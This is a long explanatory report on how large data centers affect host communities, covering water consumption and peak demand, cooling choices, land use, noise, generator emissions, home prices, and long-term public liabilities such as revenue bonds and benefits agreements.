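Withdrawal is the amount of water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or a city main. Consumption is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. The rest usually goes to a sewage plant, which can return it to a river. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, while public water customers as a whole consume about 12%. A data center could therefore have the same water bill as a laundry but return much less water to the river.

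Pacific Institute (2026) found that data centers' water withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day, so a national average is a poor guide to a particular proposal.

### Evaporative, closed-loop and air cooling

Cooling happens in two stages. First, air or liquid carries heat away from the servers. Then the building releases that heat outdoors. The second stage largely determines how much water the site consumes.

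In evaporative cooling, warm water runs through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries away heat. Minerals stay behind and build up, so the operator regularly drains some of the water (called blowdown) and replaces it. An air-cooled system passes outdoor air over sealed coils, adds electric chillers on hot days, and consumes almost no water. Many newer sites use air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather.

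A closed loop recirculates the same liquid past the servers. Developers often cite it as proof that a site will use little water, but the term may describe only the first stage of cooling. In Boone County, Indiana, a company is building a closed-loop campus that it says will need no water for most of the year. According to Han and colleagues, it has still secured up to 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. When a developer proposes a closed loop, the town should ask how the heat leaves the building and whether that step evaporates water.

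Evaporation saves electricity because it can cool water below the temperature of the air. The lowest temperature it can reach is the wet-bulb temperature, which depends on humidity and is about 72°F on a 95°F afternoon with 30% humidity. If the servers need cooling water at 84°F that afternoon, a cooling tower can supply it, but an air-cooled site has to run chillers. Some liquid-cooled AI servers can use water at about 104°F, and outdoor air could cool water to that temperature the same afternoon without chillers. Those servers don't need evaporation for as much of the year, although at least 20% or so of the heat in their racks still needs ordinary air cooling.

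Cooling with less water takes more electricity, but the increase is moderate over a year. In Nevada, one company's mostly non-evaporative site had an average PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than its evaporative site. The same difference at the example campus would be 56,000 to 89,000 megawatt-hours a year, as much electricity as 5,000 to 8,000 homes use. The increase is largest on summer afternoons, when the grid is most likely to be short of power. Han and colleagues assume a PUE difference of 0.15 at the summer peak, which would add 15 megawatts to the campus's demand.

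### WUE at the example campus

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) relates a site's water use to its computing:

WUE = liters of water consumed on site ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computing equipment

The servers at the example campus use about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year (100 megawatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). At a WUE of 1 liter per kilowatt-hour, the campus consumes 700 million liters (185 million gallons) a year, or about half a million gallons a day. If consumption is 75% of withdrawal, the campus takes about 680,000 gallons a day from the water utility and sends 170,000 to the sewer.

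A WUE of 1 is high for the industry as a whole but plausible for a site with cooling towers. Han and colleagues report 2024 averages for 12 large companies, ranging from 0.06 to 1.36. A presentation to the New Mexico Legislature (2026) gives an average of about 95 gallons per megawatt-hour, or 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. Company averages combine sites with wet and dry cooling, so a developer should give the expected WUE for its proposed site. It should also say whether the figure counts water consumed or withdrawn, since at least one large company calculates WUE from withdrawals.

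WUE leaves out the water that power plants use to make the site's electricity. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes an estimate that 472 large US data centers together account for about 300 billion liters of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it for generating electricity. Most of the water used for electricity isn't drinking water, and the power plant may be in another county, so a town's water utility can usually leave it out of its planning, though people near the plant can't ignore it. The investor group Ceres estimates that power plants' water use in Arizona could reach 14.5 billion gallons a year as data centers grow, and Grist notes that these plants are often in rural areas that may depend on groundwater.

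Air cooling uses more electricity, which increases water use at power plants, but probably not by enough to cancel the water saved on site. If power plants consumed 1 liter per kilowatt-hour, generating the extra electricity to air-cool an example campus would consume 56 million to 89 million liters a year, compared with the 700 million liters saved on site.

### Why the hottest day sets the cost

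A water utility has to size its pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day when customers use the most water. The peaking factor is that day's use divided by the average day's use. For most customers it is between 1.5 and 2.5. Cooling towers are near the top of that range, at about 2.2, and Han and colleagues use 2.5 for planning. Sites that evaporate water only in hot weather have much higher factors, because they take most of their water in a few weeks.

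The table applies their planning figures to the example campus.

| | Cooling towers | Air cooling, with evaporation in hot weather | Air cooling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WUE | 1.0 | 0.15 | Near 0 |
| Consumed in a year | 185 million gallons | 28 million gallons | Near 0 |
| Withdrawn on an average day | 680,000 gallons | 100,000 gallons | Near 0 |
| Peaking factor | 2.5 | 6.5 | Not applicable |
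| Withdrawn on the hottest day | 1.7 million gallons | 660,000 gallons | Near 0 |

The combined system consumes 85% less water over the year than cooling towers, but its demand on the hottest day is only about 60% lower, so a developer who advertises the 85% figure may still need a new water main.

Suppose a town's plant can treat 4 million gallons a day and its customers use 3 million on the hottest day. The campus's average demand would fit within the spare million gallons with either system. On the hottest day, a campus with cooling towers would need 700,000 gallons more than the plant could spare, while the combined system would leave the town little margin for a drought or new houses.

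These peaks appear in water records. In West Des Moines, Iowa, a hyperscale data center used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in its average month between 2022 and 2025. Han and colleagues infer a daily peaking factor of at least 6.45. The site uses little water in winter, but it was the water utility's largest customer over the whole of 2024 and 2025. In 2022, the utility announced that it would consider more data centers only if they could greatly reduce their peak use. In Prince William County, Virginia, the measured daily peaking factor for data centers reached 10 in 2024.

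New capacity costs roughly $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, based on 17 water projects that Han and colleagues reviewed. The range is wide because some projects only enlarge a treatment plant, while others need a new source and miles of pipe. At those prices, capacity for the example campus would cost $17 million to $68 million with cooling towers and $7 million to $26 million with the combined system.

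Air cooling would avoid that expense, but the extra electricity would cost $2.2 million to $3.6 million a year at the $40 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier for fuel and purchased power. The present value over 20 years is about $30 million to $49 million, well within the range of costs for the water capacity that cooling towers need. So if the developer has to pay the full cost of new water capacity, it may choose air cooling even if no rule requires it. If other customers pay for the pipes, cooling towers will look cheaper to the developer than they are.

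### Is the harm exaggerated?

Nationally, data centers use little water. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers withdrew an average of 68 million to 79 million gallons a day in 2024, about 0.2% of what public water systems withdraw. Even in Texas, which has many data centers, they and the power plants that supply them used only about 0.4% of the state's water in 2025, according to the University of Texas at Austin. Masley points out in *The AI water issue is fake* that on-site cooling uses only about a fifth as much water as generating the electricity does, so most of a data center's water use is indirect, as in other industries.

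Critics of data centers have also made serious mistakes. The Atlantic's *The Data Center Panic Is Overblown* describes one in a best-selling book by the journalist Karen Hao, which alleged that a Google data center could use 1,000 times as much water as a Chilean city. Hao acknowledged the error. A better projection was as much water as about 20% of the city's residents use, which is still a lot for one customer.

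Comparisons with farms and golf courses make the totals look even smaller. By DataCenterAtlas.org's conversion, the example campus would consume less water than five golf courses. But US golf courses get only 7% to 9% of their water from municipal drinking supplies, while data centers get nearly all of theirs from public systems. Comparisons with hamburgers are more misleading, because most of the water used to produce a hamburger is rain that fell on crops for cattle feed. The golf comparison is fair where the course and the data center draw on the same aquifer, and a county choosing between the two should compare their water use.

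A stronger objection to relying on the national figures is that communities depend on local water supplies. A utility in Georgia can't use spare capacity in Michigan on a hot day. Rogers, Ota and colleagues (2026) add in *The Infrastructure Equation* that developers often propose data centers in clusters, so several projects that each look manageable can together strain one source. They found that many Georgia proposals are south of Atlanta, where the state considers local water resources too small for large municipal and industrial supplies. Drought worsens the strain because supplies shrink in the same hot weather that raises cooling demand.

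The cooling method can greatly change how much water a cluster of data centers needs. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers with about 4,000 megawatts of IT load took 10.9 million gallons from Loudoun Water on their peak day in 2024. Most of them used dry cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 20 million to 50 million gallons if all had used evaporative cooling. The utility had less than 30 million gallons a day of unused capacity in 2022.

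### Measured use in The Dalles

Google has had data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, since 2006. Google (2023) reported that its sites there consumed almost 275 million gallons of water in 2021. The company compared this to the water use of three large cherry farms, and to just over half of the groundwater that a former smelter used at its peak. The smelter comparison is more useful to the city because it suggests that the area once supported a larger industrial user.

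But Google's share of the city's water supply rose from 12% in 2012 to a third in 2024, according to OPB's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). The city's firm supply, the amount it can count on, is 4.5 million gallons a day. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) takes that figure from the city's 2024 water plan. If Google consumed 75% of the water it withdrew in 2021 and its use peaked at 2.21 times the average, it would have taken about 2.2 million gallons on the hottest day, or about half the firm supply. The 2.21 ratio was measured in the part of the water system that serves one of Google's sites. The amount of water three cherry farms use can therefore be trivial for Oregon but very large for The Dalles.

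It's less clear that Google is causing the city to look for more water. The Dalles wants to take over federal forest land so it can enlarge its reservoir. Mayor Richard Mays told OPB that the city had planned to do this without Google, and Google also denies being behind the plan. When city officials complained about the coverage, OPB (2026) replied that it had reported those denials prominently and had also examined council minutes and other records. Google takes a third of the city's supply, which leaves less room for growth, but that doesn't prove that the city would have kept the reservoir at its current size without Google.

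Data centers in Hillsboro, also in Oregon, used 111 million gallons of water in 2025, only 1.76% of the city's total (City of Hillsboro, 2026). The city can treat 41.7 million gallons a day and needs about 30 million on its peak day. Hillsboro's data centers used less water than Google did in The Dalles, but the bigger difference is the size of the system that supplies them.

The revised study by Alvarez and colleagues finds sustained increases in withdrawals by public water systems in counties where data centers grew. The May version did not examine water. The study doesn't measure cooling water separately, so part of the increase could come from new residents and businesses. Higher withdrawals also don't by themselves mean a shortage. The abstract doesn't give the size of the increase, so a county can't use it to forecast its own.

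### What a community can fix in advance

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has a community benefits agreement that limits the developers to 20,000 gallons of water a day and requires closed-loop cooling, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A daily limit is better than an annual one because it also covers the hottest day. At the example campus, the same limit would rule out both systems that evaporate water, since even the combined one would take 33 times as much on the hottest day. The campus would have to use air cooling, and electricity customers might bear some of the cost. That could still be a good trade for a town with little spare water. The Lancaster agreement doesn't specify where the water will come from or how the developers must handle wastewater.

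Frederick County, Maryland, chose to replace drinking water with treated wastewater. At the developer's expense, the county will build a reclaimed-water system that can supply up to 5.3 million gallons a day for cooling. Once the system is working, the developer's maximum allocation of drinking water will fall from 1.5 million to 0.3 million gallons a day. A delay in finishing the system would leave the higher allocation in place.

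The total water available to the Frederick site could rise from 1.5 million to 5.6 million gallons a day. Using reclaimed water protects the drinking-water plant, but reclaimed water also evaporates. If a sewage plant would otherwise have returned that water to a river, less flows downstream. The Frederick agreement partly addresses this by requiring the county to help secure stored water for times when the Potomac River is low, though the county doesn't guarantee an uninterrupted supply in those periods.

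Other agreements specify the cooling method but no daily limit. Pima County, Arizona, requires air cooling and allows water only for domestic purposes such as restrooms, while St. Louis requires a closed loop with air-cooled chillers. Festus, Missouri, leaves most of the details to a later water plan, so the city has less certainty when it approves the project.

A town can also set terms for droughts. Rogers and colleagues suggest water limits that take effect when the state declares a drought, and prices that rise with use. Some utilities do the opposite on price. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) explains that a "decreasing block" rate charges less per gallon as a customer uses more, so a data center could pay a lower price than the households around it.

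Companies may offer to replace the water they consume by restoring wetlands or funding conservation. Dickinson (2026), in *Data Center Siting*, warns that these projects are often in a different watershed. They also do nothing for a water main that is too small. Han and colleagues propose a score that measures capacity instead:

Water capacity impact = (capacity the company adds − capacity it receives) ÷ capacity the town has available

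In the earlier example, the town has 1 million gallons a day to spare and the campus with cooling towers needs 1.7 million. If the company adds no capacity, the score is −1.7, and a score below −1 means the town can't supply the site. If the company pays for 2 million gallons a day of new capacity, the score is +0.3 and the town has more spare capacity than before.

### Checking the promise

Utilities often lack the data to enforce any of this, because there is no standard facility-level reporting. An interviewee told the Federation of American Scientists that the field lacks even a "common framework and lexicon". In an article by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), a utility professional calls "true capacity and discharge needs" the biggest challenge. Official statistics don't fill the gap, because they usually combine a data center's water use with that of every other customer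 on the same system.

Planning records may not help either. LAist's *Data centers are guzzling California’s water. We have no idea how much* reports that researchers looking for public environmental reviews of data centers in California found almost none outside the city of Santa Clara. Some projects avoided a full review because they were below size or water-use thresholds.

A utility can require the information as a condition of service. WaterWorld's *Water utilities urged to plan early* summarizes the association's advice to discuss the cooling method, peak demand, commissioning schedule and expansion plans with the developer before construction. The contract should require separate metering of drinking water, reclaimed water and sewage, with daily readings, because monthly totals wouldn't show whether the site had exceeded a daily limit.

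### The cost to the example county

The campus need not raise residents' water rates much if the developer pays for new capacity before construction. If the utility's customers instead paid the $17 million to $68 million for cooling towers, and one utility served all 20,000 households in the county, each household would pay $850 to $3,400, not counting what the campus would contribute through its water bills.

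Residents of Newton County, Georgia, could see their water rates rise 33% over two years, compared with about 2% in a typical year, unless the county finds outside money for upgrades to serve new industry and other growth. A data center there had asked for 6 million gallons of water a day. "We just don't have the water," said a representative of the county's water authority, whom Han and colleagues quote.

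## Land, noise, air and nearby homes

A utility's customers share the power and water costs of a data center, but the people closest to it bear most of the noise and exhaust. It also takes up land that the county could have used for something else.

### What else the land could do

The opportunity cost of land is the value of the best alternative use given up. In *A Question of Fit*, Kassir (2026) advises communities to compare a data center with other uses the site could realistically support, not with permanent vacancy.

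The sale price covers part of the cost of giving up other uses of the land. A farmer who sells to a developer presumably receives more than the land was worth to anyone else. The newsletter Progress and Poverty reports that one Loudoun County plot sold for $6 million an acre. But the price doesn't include the taxes and jobs the public would have gained from another use.

Data centers provide few jobs per acre. According to a summary by Prince William County (2024), Virginia has more than 63 million square feet of data centers on 7,200 acres, or about 8,750 square feet an acre. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) reports that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, which works out to about 1.75 workers an acre. A Google project near Kansas City was expected to bring about 30 full-time jobs on 78 acres, or about 0.4 an acre, according to testimony filed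 with the Missouri Public Service Commission.

Data centers can generate very high tax revenue per acre. Bader puts the assessed value of Loudoun's data centers at $609 a square foot, about triple that of other commercial property. The first two rows of the table are calculated from those values, using Virginia's average density and Loudoun's real property tax rate. The rows for a factory, warehouse, housing and farmland are assumptions for the example county and use its 1% tax rate. A county can replace these assumptions with its own figures by dividing the tax and jobs at existing sites by their acreage.

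| Use | Property per acre | Tax per acre a year | Permanent jobs per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun data centers, buildings only | $5.3 million | $43,000 | 1.75 (state average) |
| Other Loudoun commercial buildings | $1.8 million | $14,000 | Not available |
| Example campus, servers taxed | $8.3 million on average | $83,000 | 0.2 |
| Example campus, servers exempt | $3.3 million | $33,000 | 0.2 |
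| Factory | $3 million | $30,000 | 10 |
| Warehouse | $1.5 million | $15,000 | 5 |
| Housing | Three homes at $250,000 | $7,500 | Near 0 |
| Farmland | $8,000 | $80 | Under 0.01 |

If the state taxes servers, a data center brings in far more tax revenue than any other use in the table. If the state exempts them, a factory pays nearly as much tax and employs 50 times as many people. Housing brings in the least tax of the built uses, and its residents need schools, but a county with a housing shortage may still value it most.

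The comparison matters only if someone would build the alternative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that warehouses would fill 100 of the 300 acres from year 4. The expected tax is $750,000 a year, with a present value of about $8 million over the 20 years, far less than the $320 million the campus would bring after services. If factories were certain to fill the whole site from year 4, their tax would be worth $97 million. They would also employ 3,000 people, and if half were residents who each gained $10,000 a year, that would add $162 million. Few rural counties could count on such an offer, but a county with a serious manufacturer waiting should include it in the comparison.

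Developers tend to compare a data center with a weaker alternative use of the land. Prologis' *How data centers benefit communities and power the digital economy* describes land that would yield $500,000 in property tax over 20 years in commercial use and $500 million as a data center. At a 1% rate, $500,000 over 20 years is the tax on $2.5 million of property, so the alternative was probably a very small building or nearly empty land.

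The acreage in an application also understates the land affected. FFXnow reports that Dominion Energy proposed a 5-acre substation and 120-foot-tall transmission lines in Fairfax County, Virginia, to serve one data center project and other demand. Companies may also expand, as Google did when it bought another 236 acres near its Kansas City site. Buffers between data centers and homes can affect land around the campus too. Linn County, Iowa, requires data centers to stand 1,000 feet from residentially zoned property, according to Inside Climate News' *Facing Its Third Data Center, an Iowa County Rolls Out Extensive Zoning*. If the example county applied the same distance to new homes around a square 300-acre campus, the buffer would cover about 400 acres, more than the campus.

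The American Farm Bureau Federation warns that the conversion of farmland is often permanent and that speculation can push land prices beyond what farmers can pay, according to RFD-TV's *Data Centers Bring Growth Pressures to Farm Country*. A data center boom may therefore help farmers who own their land and hurt those who rent. Frederick County's *Critical Digital Infrastructure* sets a goal of preserving five acres of farmland for each new acre of data center, which would mean 1,500 acres for the 300-acre example campus. Preservation protects those acres from later development, but the county would still lose 300 acres of farmland.

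### Measuring a hum

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. The decibel level therefore rises slowly as identical machines are added. A campus that Aligned Data Centers is building near Adamstown, Maryland, would have 308 rooftop chillers, which together would produce about 25 decibels more than one chiller at the same distance. Outdoors, the level drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance from a compact source doubles.

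Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, or dBA, which give less weight to low frequencies because people hear them less well. The reduction is about 39 decibels at 31.5 hertz, according to News From The States, and about 17 at 120 hertz. A 60-decibel hum at 120 hertz therefore measures about 43 dBA.

Data centers produce a lot of sound in that range. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, reviewed the public record and found that complaints mostly concern a continuous tone, usually between 70 and 140 hertz. Transformers on the North American grid hum at about 120 hertz. The main tone of a fan depends on its design:

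Frequency in hertz = number of blades × revolutions per minute ÷ 60

Consultants found a 118-hertz tone in broadcast audio from a North Dakota site, which matches the tone of a six-blade fan turning at 1,180 revolutions per minute. Low-frequency sound travels far, and it bends around barriers and passes through walls more easily than higher-pitched sound.

C-weighted decibels (dBC) discount low frequencies much less than A-weighted decibels (dBA). Under a German standard, a dBC reading at least 20 above the dBA reading suggests that dBA alone is inadequate. That test could still miss strong low-frequency tones. New fans at Amazon data centers beside the Great Oak subdivision in Prince William County cut noise there from about 58–65 dBA to 48–55 dBA. Residents put the cost at $30 million. Average readings after the work were 60–63 dBC, so the gap was probably below 20, but residents still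 recorded strong tones at 70–130 hertz. A narrowband spectrum, which shows the level at each frequency, would reveal such tones.

The evidence on noise exposure near data centers is poor. Reported levels range from 39 to above 70 dBA, but some readings come from residents' own meters and others from positions next to the equipment. Noisy sites are also overrepresented, because people rarely measure noise where nobody has complained. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed measurements at a named US hyperscale site and no study of health near data centers. Research on other sources of low-frequency noise consistently links it to annoyance, but the evidence that it disturbs sleep is weaker.

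### A number, a place and a test schedule

A negotiated noise limit can be much stricter than zoning. In Frederick County, Maryland, an agreement with the developer Catellus limits noise to 55 dBA at any boundary of the data center campus. The industrial zoning would allow 70 dBA, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiated limit permits about a thirty-second as much sound energy. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that the county announced the agreement on September 1. The county's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* page calls it a draft.

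Noise at a 55 dBA limit is still noticeable at night. A constant 55 dBA would give a day-night level, a 24-hour average that adds 10 decibels to night noise, of about 61. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list a day-night level of 55 as the federal benchmark for avoiding outdoor annoyance. Noise at a home on the boundary could therefore exceed the benchmark, but at a home four times as far from the equipment it would be about 43 dBA, with a day-night level of 49.

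Where noise is measured can matter as much as the numerical limit. Moving the measurement point from 500 to 2,000 feet from the equipment lowers the reading by about 12 decibels. At the Aligned campus, also in Frederick County, an acoustics consultant told planners that the noise limit applied at the nearest agricultural property rather than at the site boundary, according to Government Technology's *Frederick County, Md., Data Center Project Expansion Approved*. The consultant modeled noise at 70 dBA beside one building, which met the industrial limit without screening. The planning commission still required 22-foot concrete walls around some generators.

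Without a test schedule, residents have to prove a violation themselves. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has detailed noise terms but no decibel limit, and it can request testing only through a complaint, at most once every two years. Festus, Missouri, sets a limit of 60 decibels at the residential property line. St. Louis requires a yearly independent noise report and restricts generator tests to certain weekday hours, but sets no decibel limit.

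A good rule would combine all three elements, with a separate limit for low-frequency sound. Bray and Dominici propose measuring for at least 72 hours, and preferably five to seven days including a weekend, with calibrated meters and a control site for background noise. A town should also test before construction and repeat the test on hot nights, when the cooling equipment runs hardest. Models aren't precise enough to replace these tests, since Bray and Dominici estimate a realistic error of 5 to 8 decibels in modeled noise levels at homes. A site modeled at 52 dBA could therefore exceed a limit of 55 dBA.

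Loudoun's experience shows that enforcing a dBA limit may not resolve residents' noise complaints. A county supervisor saw readings of 51–53 dBA at a home near the Vantage campus, which runs on gas turbines. Those readings were under the limit of 55, but residents complained of a hum and vibration. The county has never issued a noise violation there. Staff estimated that software and training to regulate tonal noise would cost $1,000, but warned that such a rule could put Loudoun at a "competitive disadvantage". The county decided against the rule.

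### Generators and turbines

Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. A diesel generator without controls emits about 15 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.33 for an efficient gas plant, based on the emission factors in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid.

The Aligned campus's permit application to the Maryland Department of the Environment covers 168 diesel generators of 3,000 kilowatts each and four of 1,000 kilowatts each, a total of 508 megawatts. If all of them ran at full power for an hour without controls, they would emit 7.7 metric tons of NOx. The 168 larger generators will have catalytic systems, which can remove around 90% of the NOx once the exhaust is hot but remove less during short tests.

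Generators rarely run that much. In 2023, diesel generators at Virginia data centers emitted only 7% of what their permits allowed, mostly during maintenance, according to Henrico Citizen's account of JLARC's findings. Data centers produced less than 4% of Northern Virginia's NOx emissions. That share is reassuring for the region, but it doesn't measure how much NOx people living next to the generators breathe.

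On-site gas turbines are a bigger concern than diesel generators because they can run all year. If the example campus tested 125 megawatts of uncontrolled diesel generators for an hour a month, it would emit about 23 metric tons of NOx a year. If it made all its electricity from gas at the rate above, it would emit about 290 metric tons a year. Small turbines without good controls would probably emit more, since they burn more fuel for the same electricity.

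To price the health damage, economists estimate the emissions, model how much pollution reaches people, use medical research to estimate the extra illnesses and deaths, and multiply each by a dollar value. They base the value for deaths on what people pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

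The damage per metric ton depends heavily on how many people live downwind. At an assumed $10,000 per ton, the generator tests at the example campus would do $230,000 of harm a year and the turbines $2.9 million. The present values of that harm over 20 years are about $3 million and $40 million. Some of it belongs on the board's separate list of effects on outsiders, along with the harm from distant power plants' emissions if the campus uses grid power.

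### Home prices near the campus and across the county

According to Brookings, Bahar and Wright find in their revised results that home prices rose 2% to 5% where companies built data centers, compared with places where companies canceled them. Alvarez and colleagues also find sustained increases at the county level. These averages include homes many miles from any data center.

Studies of nearby homes give less favorable results, though they differ on how much prices fall. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026) compared properties within 1.5 miles of data centers in Virginia and Texas with others 5 to 10 miles away, before and after completion. Small data centers had no detectable effect, but mid-size and large ones reduced nearby prices by about 1.3% to 1.8%. Rents also fell near the larger sites. The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings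 on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) describes a nationwide study that found a 6.8% drop near hyperscale data centers, fading beyond about 14 kilometers.

Two other studies found no harm to home prices. Schar School of Policy and Government's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports higher prices closer to data centers in Northern Virginia. It compares 2023 sales, so it can't show how a home's price changed after a data center opened, and expensive homes and data centers may both be near the same highways and jobs. Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern* describes a developer-commissioned study that found no significant difference between homes within 1.5 miles of four Indiana data centers and the surrounding market. That study covered only four sites, so it could easily have missed an effect as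 small as Liu's.

A county's average home value can rise even if the homes nearest a data center lose value, because tax cuts and new demand for housing affect the whole county while noise affects only a few streets. Suppose the example county has 20,000 homes worth $250,000 each. If 200 homes near the campus lose 6.8% of their value and the rest gain 3%, the average still rises by 2.9%.

Liu's estimate is also relative to homes farther away. If home values rose 3% across the county and nearby homes did 1.5% worse, their owners would still gain about 1.5%. The 6.8% estimate is harder to reconcile with a county-wide gain, because a circle with a 14-kilometer radius covers about 240 square miles, a large part of many counties.

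Higher home prices aren't a net benefit to residents in the way that higher pay is. A 3% rise would add about $150 million to the value of the example county's homes. Owners who sell would gain, but their buyers would pay that much more. If rents also rose 3%, a tenant paying $1,000 a month would pay $360 more a year, with no increase in wages to cover it. Home prices also partly reflect lower taxes and better services, so adding the $150 million to the tax revenue in a cost-benefit analysis would count some of the gain twice.

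Losses in home value near the campus are more useful, because they put a rough price on noise, traffic and spoiled views. For the 200 nearest homes, a 1.5% loss is $3,750 each, or $750,000 in total, and a 6.8% loss is $17,000 each, or $3.4 million. These losses happen once, so over several years they are far below the $10,000 a year per household used earlier to illustrate an uneven outcome. Averages over a mile or more could hide much larger losses at the closest homes, and a resident who can't sleep may be harmed more than the drop in the home's price suggests. But even $3.4 million is less than two months of the campus's full property tax, so the county could afford to compensate these owners.

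## Long-term public liabilities and the contract terms that cover them

Some public costs of a data center continue after it shuts down, unlike its noise and exhaust. A durable public liability is a cost that a local government, a utility's customers or other residents still have to pay after a project's benefits have shrunk or ended. Some are fixed from the start, such as a loan for a water main. Others are contingent, meaning they come due only if something goes wrong.

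### What a closed campus could leave behind

A town that borrows to build waterworks, sewers or roads for a data center expects the operator's bills and taxes to cover the loan. If the operator leaves, the town must still repay it. An electric utility can end up with lines and substations that no other customer needs, although exit fees may cover part of the cost.

A tax break can outlast the jobs that justified it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many agreements run for 10 to 20 years, and that better technology could reduce how many employees a data center needs. If that happened, the company would keep its tax break unless the contract tied it to employment.

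When a data center closes, someone has to remove the batteries, diesel tanks, chillers and old servers, and perhaps demolish buildings that suit no other use. The owner will probably do this in order to sell a valuable site, but has a reason to abandon one that is worth less than the cleanup would cost.

All these risks are worse if the only liable party has no money. That can happen when a developer signs through a single-project company, because the parent isn't responsible for that company's debts unless it signs a guarantee. In Montgomery County, for example, Google's deal is through an affiliate called Kinetic Site Ventures LLC, according to ABC 17 News.

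Nobody has good data on how often large campuses close, so the estimates below for the example campus are only an illustration. They assume a 20% chance that the campus closes permanently at the end of year 10.

Expected loss today = probability × loss ÷ 1.04ᵗ

Here t is the number of years until the loss.

| Liability | Assumption | Probability | Loss at the time | Expected loss today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
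| Water and sewer debt | $30 million borrowed for 20 years at 4%; no other user for the capacity | 20% | $18 million | $2.4 million |
| Unused power equipment | $60 million, recovered over 40 years; the campus's payments end in year 12 | 20% | $4.6 million for the county's households | $0.6 million |
| Abatement that outlasts jobs | Campus stays open, but posts fall from 60 to 20 after year 10 | 30% | $400,000 a year in residents' pay | $0.7 million |
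| Demolition and cleanup | Campus closes and the owner doesn't pay | 10% | $20 million | $1.4 million |
| Subsidiary without money | Last tax bill on the servers goes unpaid | 10% | $5 million | $0.3 million |

The total is about $5 million. The county's $5 million road isn't in the table because the earlier service costs include it. The power figure is small because the county's households buy only 11% of the electricity that the utility sells to its other customers. If a cooperative served only those households, they would bear the full $42 million still owed on the equipment, and the expected loss would be $5.2 million.

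The county will most likely lose nothing. But if the campus closes and its owner abandons it, residents could face about $48 million in costs within two years, or $2,400 per household.

Closure would also end the tax revenue. At full tax, the payments for years 11 to 20 are worth $139 million today, so a 20% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $28 million, about five times the combined liabilities in the table. Lost revenue isn't itself a liability, but it can create one if the county has borrowed against the money or used it to hire permanent staff.

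### Who repays an $85 billion bond

In April 2026 the aldermen of Warrenton, Missouri, voted 4–2 for a plan that allows $85 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data center. The city had 8,429 residents at the last census, so the bonds come to about $10 million per resident. Residents don't have to repay the bonds, but the Federation of American Scientists uses the ratio to show how large the deal is for such a small city.

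Montgomery County's bonds work the same way. For $100 million of servers, the steps are roughly these:

1. The city issues $100 million of bonds, and the company buys them.
2. The city uses the money to buy the company's servers.
3. The city leases the servers back to the company, for rent equal to the payments due on the bonds.
4. The city passes the rent to the bondholder, which is the company.

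The company is therefore paying itself, and most of the transaction can consist of accounting entries. If the company fails, the rent and bond payments stop, and the bondholder takes the loss because the bonds are payable only from the rent. The city's cost is the tax revenue it forgoes.

The $85 billion is also a ceiling, and the size of a bond issue is a poor guide even to the size of the data center. The Warren County Record (2026) reports that the developer, Crusoe, expects to spend about $8.4 billion on equipment at first and $8.25 billion every six years to replace it. Over 20 years that would total about $33 billion, leaving more than $50 billion for higher prices or expansion. De Soto, Kansas, has a $50 billion ceiling for a project with an initial investment of $3.1 billion. The City of De Soto's *Data Center Campus Project* explains that the ceiling covers many rounds of new equipment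 and isn't city funding. In *Independence approves hyperscale AI data center, issues $150 billion in bonds*, Ledonne reports that Independence, Missouri, approved $150.6 billion for Nebius. Brown reports $22 billion of bonds for a $1.8 billion project in Ferguson.

A town takes on risk if it promises to repay project bonds from its own revenue. In KCUR's *Liberty welcomes AI data center with $200 million in tax breaks*, the development director of Liberty, Missouri, says the developer will buy the city's $1.4 billion of bonds and the city won't back them. The director says other cities do back theirs but doesn't name any. In 2010, Moberly, Missouri, backed a $39 million bond issue to build an artificial sweetener factory. The company missed a payment the next year, while the factory was still unfinished. The city refused to cover the debt, and a rating agency cut the city's credit rating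 to junk.

A council can check the city's exposure by asking who will buy the bonds and whether the bond documents limit repayment to the company's rent. Because the city becomes the legal owner of the servers, it should also require the company to cover any claims arising from them and to take back title before leaving.

The public can still lose the payments a company promises in place of tax. On December 1, Callaway County, Missouri, approved a tax break for another possible Crusoe data center. Higgins (2026), in *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center*, reports that the company will instead pay toward services such as healthcare and law enforcement. In Warrenton, the promised payments include $45 million to the county sheriff's department over 15 years. A sheriff who hires deputies with that money will need it every year, so a guarantee of the payments would help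 the county more than any assurance about the bonds.

### What ten agreements cover

Such payments often appear in a community benefits agreement, a binding contract in which a developer promises payments, limits or services to a community. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* compares these contracts with ordinances, which apply to every data center in the area and go through public comment. A contract can be more specific, but it covers only one project and may give residents less chance to comment. Officials told the Federation that a contract should supplement an ordinance because a contract can't fix a gap in the zoning code.

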